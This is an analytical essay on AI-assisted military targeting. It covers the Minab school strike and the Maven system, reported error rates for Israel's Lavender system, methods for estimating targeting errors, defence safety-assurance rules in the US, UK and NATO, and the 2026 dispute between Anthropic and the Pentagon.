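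Some accounts describe the 13,000 as strikes and others as targets, but one target may take several strikes. The White House sorted targets by type, listing more than 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence. If those labels came from planners' records, a civilian building wrongly listed as a military site would count as a military target.

The Pentagon has also published usage figures for the software. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of the Maven Smart System rose 89 per cent in a month, and that peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, rose about 45-fold to some 20 billion. These figures show that staff found a use for the software, but not that their decisions improved. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war, and neither it nor Palantir, which builds the system, would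 comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times. Other death tolls run as high as 175. Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, which the Pentagon has not published.

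The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and it had a painted playground and a football pitch by 2018. A US analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was recommended as a target for the first day.

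Officials disagree about how far AI was to blame. In March, some told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error, as Klare reports. Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts are partly compatible, because people left the record out of date and others may then have trusted software to catch a mistake that nobody had set it to look for.

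Adding reviewers would have helped little if they had all relied on the same database entry, as the two watch-list checks relied on the same faulty record. A team that mapped the civilian surroundings might have used other evidence. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from either team reviewed the site, and Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions.

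The same errors can happen without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners picked the wrong building and databases did not show the embassy there. To estimate what Maven contributed at Minab, investigators would need to know whether staff working at the older, slower pace would have noticed the school. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but they did not say how long anyone spent checking this site.

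Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which also relied on Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers later told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

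United Nations investigators examined the US strike in Minab and a second US strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

These cases don't give an error rate, because investigators chose them for the harm they caused. The first 1,000 targets include one known error and may include others. Maven's 60 per cent accuracy at recognising objects can't be applied to all 1,000, because many were fixed sites from existing records. An independent team could estimate the rate by investigating a random sample. If it checked 300 of the 13,000 targets and found no mistaken identity, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1 per cent, or 130 targets, with 95 per cent confidence.

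### Lavender

The most widely quoted error rate in AI-assisted targeting is the 10 per cent reported for Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. They also said that it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

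About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man using a phone his brother had given him, and the same officer said phones passed to relatives or other men caused most of the errors.

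Israel's military, the IDF, denies much of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It also said its directives require analysts to check each target independently. Even if those directives exist, the officers' account of 20-second checks could be true, because the officers were describing what happened in practice.

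The two accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit set the threshold and that people made the final decisions.

One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked on the basis of the sample.

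### What a 10 per cent error rate means

An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 marked people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people. These figures estimate how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were wrongly killed.

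The result applies only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. One officer said that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when it ran short of targets, and that the system then marked police and civil defence workers. Suppose 20,000 people were above the original threshold, with 10 per cent errors, and lowering it added 17,000 more, with 30 per cent errors (both splits are invented). The list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent.

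The rate also depends on who counted as a correct match. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample counted such people as Hamas affiliates, the share of marked people who were not fighters would be higher than 10 per cent.

The 10 per cent figure concerns precision and contains no information about recall, because staff sampled only people whom the system had marked. With 33,300 correct matches, recall depends entirely on how many operatives there were:

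| Operatives in the population (invented) | Correctly marked | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 33,300 | 1,700 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 33,300 | 16,700 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 33,300 | 66,700 | 33% |

To measure recall, the army would have had to investigate people whom Lavender had not marked. With the figures in the second row, a random sample of 300 of Gaza's roughly 2.26 million other residents would contain only about two operatives, too few for a useful estimate.

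### Whether AI reduces or increases civilian harm

AI could reduce harm by catching mistakes that people miss. Software could compare old and new images of every proposed target and flag changes such as a new wall or football pitch. After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it had already caught some anomalies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argued in Breaking Defense that people and machines checking each other could greatly reduce errors. People also make fatal mistakes without AI. One of the Israeli officers said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

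The opposing argument is that AI lets armed forces strike more targets with less time to check each one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but concludes that the evidence from Gaza points more to speed than accuracy. If a force strikes 100 targets a day and 3 per cent are wrong, it makes 3 errors a day. If AI cuts the error rate to 1 per cent but raises the pace to 1,000 strikes a day, the force makes 10, so daily errors rise even though each strike is less likely to be wrong.

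The disagreement is largely about whether AI changes the total number of targets. If a force would have struck the same 13,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, then cutting the error rate from 3 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of errors from 390 to 130. If AI allows it to attack people or places it would otherwise have left alone, the number of errors could rise. The Lavender reports support the second possibility. According to the officers, the army had previously reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders, because such strikes often killed whole families. When it extended them to junior militants, its staff could not investigate so many people one by one, so it turned to automation.

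Better identification also can't prevent the deaths of civilians near a correctly identified target. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes each kill one marked man and ten civilians in his home. With a 10 per cent error rate, 1,010 civilians die, compared with 1,000 if identification is perfect. In that case, the choice of weapon, the place and the number of civilian deaths permitted matter far more than the accuracy of the list.

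### Data that could settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from comparing strikes planned with and without AI against similar targets. If the true error rates were 1 and 2 per cent, investigators would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Iran campaign included enough strikes, but if planners used Maven for nearly all of them, there is no comparison group. An armed force could create one by giving a new function to some planning teams before others. It would also have to record whether AI had proposed each target, ranked it or only displayed it.

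An independent investigator would then have to examine the outcomes, including strikes that drew no complaint. The Pentagon has the targeting records but is judging its own conduct. Outside investigators can collect evidence of deaths but can't see why planners chose a target. An inquiry would need both the records and the evidence of deaths, and it should count civilian deaths at correctly identified targets separately from misidentifications.

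Armed forces should also record how long each reviewer spent on a target, what evidence they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said people would always make the final decision and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. His statement doesn't specify how much of the saved time staff spend on checking.

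A force can test this without striking anything. It could add 100 false targets, including former military buildings that are now schools, to an exercise's target list and give the same list to teams with and without AI. If the unaided teams rejected 80 of them and the AI-assisted teams rejected 60, the system would have doubled the number of false targets approved, from 20 to 40. The teams should work at the pace of a real campaign, since a reviewer who catches a school when given an hour may miss it in 72 seconds.

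## Who accepts the remaining risk, and on what evidence?

An exercise might show that AI-assisted teams approve 40 of 100 false targets, but it can't show whether 40 is too many. In the US military, a named official has to make that judgement. MIL-STD-882E requires the right official to accept a known risk before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The Pentagon's acquisition rules call for a more senior official to accept risks with higher ratings on the risk matrix.

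| Risk rating | Official who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the senior buyer for a whole military service or agency |
| Serious | Programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes |
| Medium or Low | Programme manager |

A representative of the system's users must also formally agree to any High or Serious risk. In November 2025 the department began replacing programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who presumably take over responsibility for accepting Serious risks.

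The standard allows any level of risk if a senior enough official accepts it. The way staff calculate a rating can therefore determine who accepts the risk. In the earlier example of the ranking tool and the unfamiliar dialect, the remaining risk was High when measured per year and Medium when measured per report. One of the most senior buyers in the service would decide whether to accept a High risk, while the programme manager, whose job is to deliver the tool, would decide on a Medium one.

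Separate offices approve a system's safety, cyber security and compliance with law and ethics. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a system can pass each review and still be dangerous. In their example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but neither considers whether a doctored image could make the robot move unsafely.

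### What an assurance case must show

An assurance case brings the evidence from these reviews into one structured argument. In the framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed in 2025, the top-level claim follows their definition of assurance: within its defined scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risks. Developers then break this into smaller claims. For the ranking tool, they might include these:

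| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analysts find more relevant reports with the tool | A randomised trial against current practice |
| The tool seldom ranks a serious warning too low | Planted warnings, including some in unfamiliar dialects |
| Analysts catch most of its mistakes | Measured over-reliance and under-reliance |
| An opponent can't easily hide a report from it | Red-team results, with the hours and access the team had |
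| Staff will notice if it gets worse | Logs, regular tests and a named person who reviews them |

The framework has three phases. In the first, "prepare", the developers describe the mission, how staff do the work now, which AI components the system has and how people might misuse it. They write the claims, decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it, and plan how to monitor the system in service. Making these choices before testing stops a team from picking whichever measure gives the best result.

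In the second phase, "establish", the team tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and checks that each fix worked. The team tests for hazards first and later measures performance in realistic conditions. The phase ends only when the relevant stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim.

The third phase, "maintain", lasts as long as the system is in use. Staff monitor the system, collect operators' complaints, control which version is running and investigate incidents. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Acceptance lapses if the system moves outside its defined scope or its risks become unacceptable.

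In their framework, Kapusta and colleagues leave the hardest choices to each programme. They don't define "unacceptable", prescribe a test method or say who should do what. They expect clear requirements to speed up approval, but acknowledge that programmes need more detail to apply the framework.

A detailed safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. An official who receives a safety case should therefore ask who tried to prove it wrong.

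### Whether confidence in a case can be a number

An official might also ask how confident to be in the case. Suppose it depends on ten claims all being true, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. If their doubts are unrelated, they can be 60 per cent sure of the whole case (0.95^10). But that could fall to 50 per cent if at most one claim can be false, or rise to 95 per cent if their only doubt is about something all ten claims depend on.

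In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such techniques. They found that proponents usually supported a technique with a worked example instead of an experiment or historical data. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, the techniques gave implausible results. A simple averaging rule shows how this can happen. If reviewers are certain of nine claims and know that the tenth is false, their average confidence is 90 per cent, although the case has failed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

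Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby replied to this kind of criticism in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They agree that no single number can express confidence in a case. They want reviewers to check first that the argument is logically sound, then search for reasons it might be false, and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Probabilities can help, for example by showing which claim most needs better evidence.

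The dispute matters less for claims that testers can measure. Conservative Bayesian inference can give a defensible probability that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, if its assumptions hold. No comparable calculation exists for the claim that the team has thought of every serious hazard. An official should therefore see the two kinds of claim separately, without a combined score.

### The US rules

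President Trump set the current national policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, whose guidance had prohibited some uses of AI and required minimum tests for high-impact ones. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to have four properties. An agency could look for evidence of each with methods described in earlier sections:

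| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, in given conditions | Upper confidence bound on the failure rate |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | Tests with new sensors, places and opponents |
| Steerability | Lets people shape its internal behaviour towards set objectives | Violation rates with and without explicit limits |
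| Controllability | Lets people monitor it and correct it | Drills in which staff detect a fault and stop the system |

NSPM-11 sets no minimum for any of these. It defines robustness more broadly than the 2025 framework's top-level claim, which covers only the system's defined scope. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard testing methods to the White House, which will review them before any are published. Some may remain classified. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

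NSPM-11 also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC calls these protections "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day target for fielding new models, which limits how long officials have to gather evidence. Under the 2025 framework, a new model would probably count as a major change and require a fresh assessment. Officials could rerun thousands of stored test questions in 30 days, but they could not learn whether analysts come to over-rely on the model after several months. An agency could gain time by testing models before their public release, if vendors agreed.

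The strategy also lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. Its waiver board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons before full production, but it could presumably waive the department's own manual on testing AI, including the rule that developers must never see the independent test set. That would give officials less evidence for their decisions without lowering the risk.

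A September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems shifts the burden of proof further. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If tests point to "low or manageable" risk, officials will issue interim approvals while staff finish the paperwork. "Manageable" isn't one of the four ratings in MIL-STD-882E, so different officials could read it differently. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

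The memo also bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That could save months without losing any evidence. Deciding which changes are material is difficult for AI, because retraining can have side effects.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons need additional approvals under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive's requirements include a review by senior officials both before development and before deployment, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiment with Kahn and was a Pentagon official when the directive came out, said that it doesn't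 prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Three officials must approve a weapon at each of two stages, before development and before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

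The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A platform such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, probably falls outside the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring more targeting software under review. The experience at Minab makes this easier to justify, but the review would help only if it covered the databases the software relies on. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for keeping the existing definitions and tightening them.

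NSPM-11 required an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early November, so the 2023 version still seems to apply.

### What GAO found

The Pentagon has had trouble meeting its own less formal standards. In 2021 it adopted six tenets for responsible AI, on matters such as oversight, testing and staff training. GAO reviewed their implementation in October 2026 and surveyed officials about ten AI projects, receiving one response for each. KJZZ describes the respondents as ten officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as ten parts of the department.

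| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Said project requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the division that supports responsible AI | 3 of 10 |
| Planned steps still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

The six teams that had identified risks may have been doing their jobs well, since every serious system has some. The answers about monitoring are more worrying because the third phase of the assurance framework depends on monitoring. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have had a monitoring plan to describe.

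The survey can't show how common these problems are across the department's 378 AI use cases, because GAO did not choose the ten at random. Even if it had, three uncertain answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

The staffing figure is a count of posts, so it doesn't have this problem. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was reorganising. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times. Four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage.

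The number of independent testers has also fallen. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. Congress created this office in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes would judge weapons before full production. With fewer testers, officials must rely more on evidence from the developers and programme offices, which want the system approved.

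### The British standard and NATO's principles

The United Kingdom holds individuals more directly responsible for residual risk. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence made named people, called duty holders, personally accountable for military activities that put lives at risk. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds a senior officer for responsible AI in each major defence organisation. Project teams must assess ethical risks at the start and throughout a system's life, as well as meeting the existing safety rules.

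A duty holder must show that a risk to life is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The second test comes from the British case *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer could decline a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. MIL-STD-882E is more lenient, because under it programmes should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

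The dialect check on the ranking tool shows how ALARP works. The check prevents an expected 0.9 missed warnings a year, but it takes a tenth of the analysts' reading time. If they therefore read 20 fewer of the tool's highly ranked reports each day, the unit would lose at most 3.5 relevant reports a day, or about 1,300 a year. The duty holder would have to decide whether that loss is grossly disproportionate to preventing 0.9 missed warnings a year, each of which could lead to a fatal attack. If the lost reports are mostly routine, the loss probably isn't grossly disproportionate, and the unit must keep the check.

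ALARP requires someone to look for further safeguards even when the risk is already below a fixed limit. The test works poorly when nobody can estimate how much a safeguard would help, as with many defences against an adaptive opponent. "Gross disproportion" also has no fixed meaning, so two duty holders could reasonably disagree.

NATO's rules are looser. In 2021 its members adopted six principles for military AI, including reliability, traceability and governability, which covers the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each member still approves its own systems under national rules, but NATO must decide about the systems it buys. It did so in 2025, when it bought a version of the Maven Smart System about six months after setting out its requirements.

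### Established risk thresholds and general-purpose AI

Officials who apply any of these rules still have to decide how much risk is too much. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers are taking over this decision. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. They accuse developers of using fears of an arms race with China and of human extinction to justify fielding systems that would fail established safety engineering standards. They also say developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and weakened their meaning.

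Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that the public's risk of death from nuclear power should never exceed about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk, and decision-makers who answer to the public should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West note that he held this view during the nuclear arms race.

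An agency could apply Starr's limits to some military systems, such as an automated air-defence system protecting a base with 5,000 people. The upper limit would allow the system to kill one of them by accident every two years on average, and the design target would allow one such death every 20,000 years. No test could demonstrate that the system meets the design target, and the agency might well find the upper limit too high. The limits are less useful for a tool that summarises reports, because a bad summary harms people only through other people's decisions.

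Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Ish and colleagues had similar doubts. But an agency still needs to know how often people make the same mistakes, since keeping people in the job also carries risk.

The main objection to using old thresholds is that the methods behind them don't suit general-purpose models. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and Kapusta and colleagues say that processes designed for predictable software can be inadequate. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute part of the difficulty to developers who don't say precisely what their systems are for. An agency can fix that part by approving a particular use, such as translating manuals, instead of the whole model.

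These objections are better reasons for new methods than for new thresholds, because a death matters as much when a language model causes it as when a faulty valve does. But approving each use separately can miss how small risks add up. If the same person were exposed to all 378 of the Pentagon's AI use cases, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them in a year, their total annual risk would be nearly 4 per cent. An agency would need a limit on the combined risk from all its systems as well as on the risk from each one.

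Khlaaf and Myers West are right that developers shouldn't set the limit on acceptable risk, but they overstate how firm the old military thresholds were. MIL-STD-882E lets a senior official accept even a High risk. Its main safeguard is that someone with the proper authority has to sign to accept the risk, and a developer's own safety policy can't replace that signature.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

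In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier could limit how the military uses its models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

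Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on grounds of reliability. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to power them. He gave no failure rate. The Pentagon's demand was about authority, and the lawfulness of a use doesn't determine how often the system will fail at it.

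Each side has evidence the other lacks. Anthropic knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in its own tests, while the Pentagon knows the sensors, targets and opponents the model would encounter. The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders answer for the use of force and that a supplier shouldn't be able to withdraw a system during a war. Anthropic can reply that it shouldn't have to sell a product for a use it believes is unsafe.

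NSPM-11 adopted the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change a system that troops depend on. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. These rules give the government control over the system but no more evidence that the system is reliable.

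Under Starr's division of labour, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would get all it wanted. Anthropic would measure the risk but not decide whether to accept it. The Pentagon would have to work within limits set through democratic debate, because Starr thought military organisations put too much weight on preserving the state and too little on individual lives.

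If the Pentagon wanted to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 would require senior officials to review the weapon. But the department's manual on testing AI excludes generative models until better methods exist, so those officials would have no standard test. A contract could require Anthropic to share its failure data and let independent testers measure the model in realistic conditions, while the officials kept the final decision. That evidence could settle whether the model was reliable enough, but not the argument over surveillance, because better reliability would not remove Anthropic's objection.
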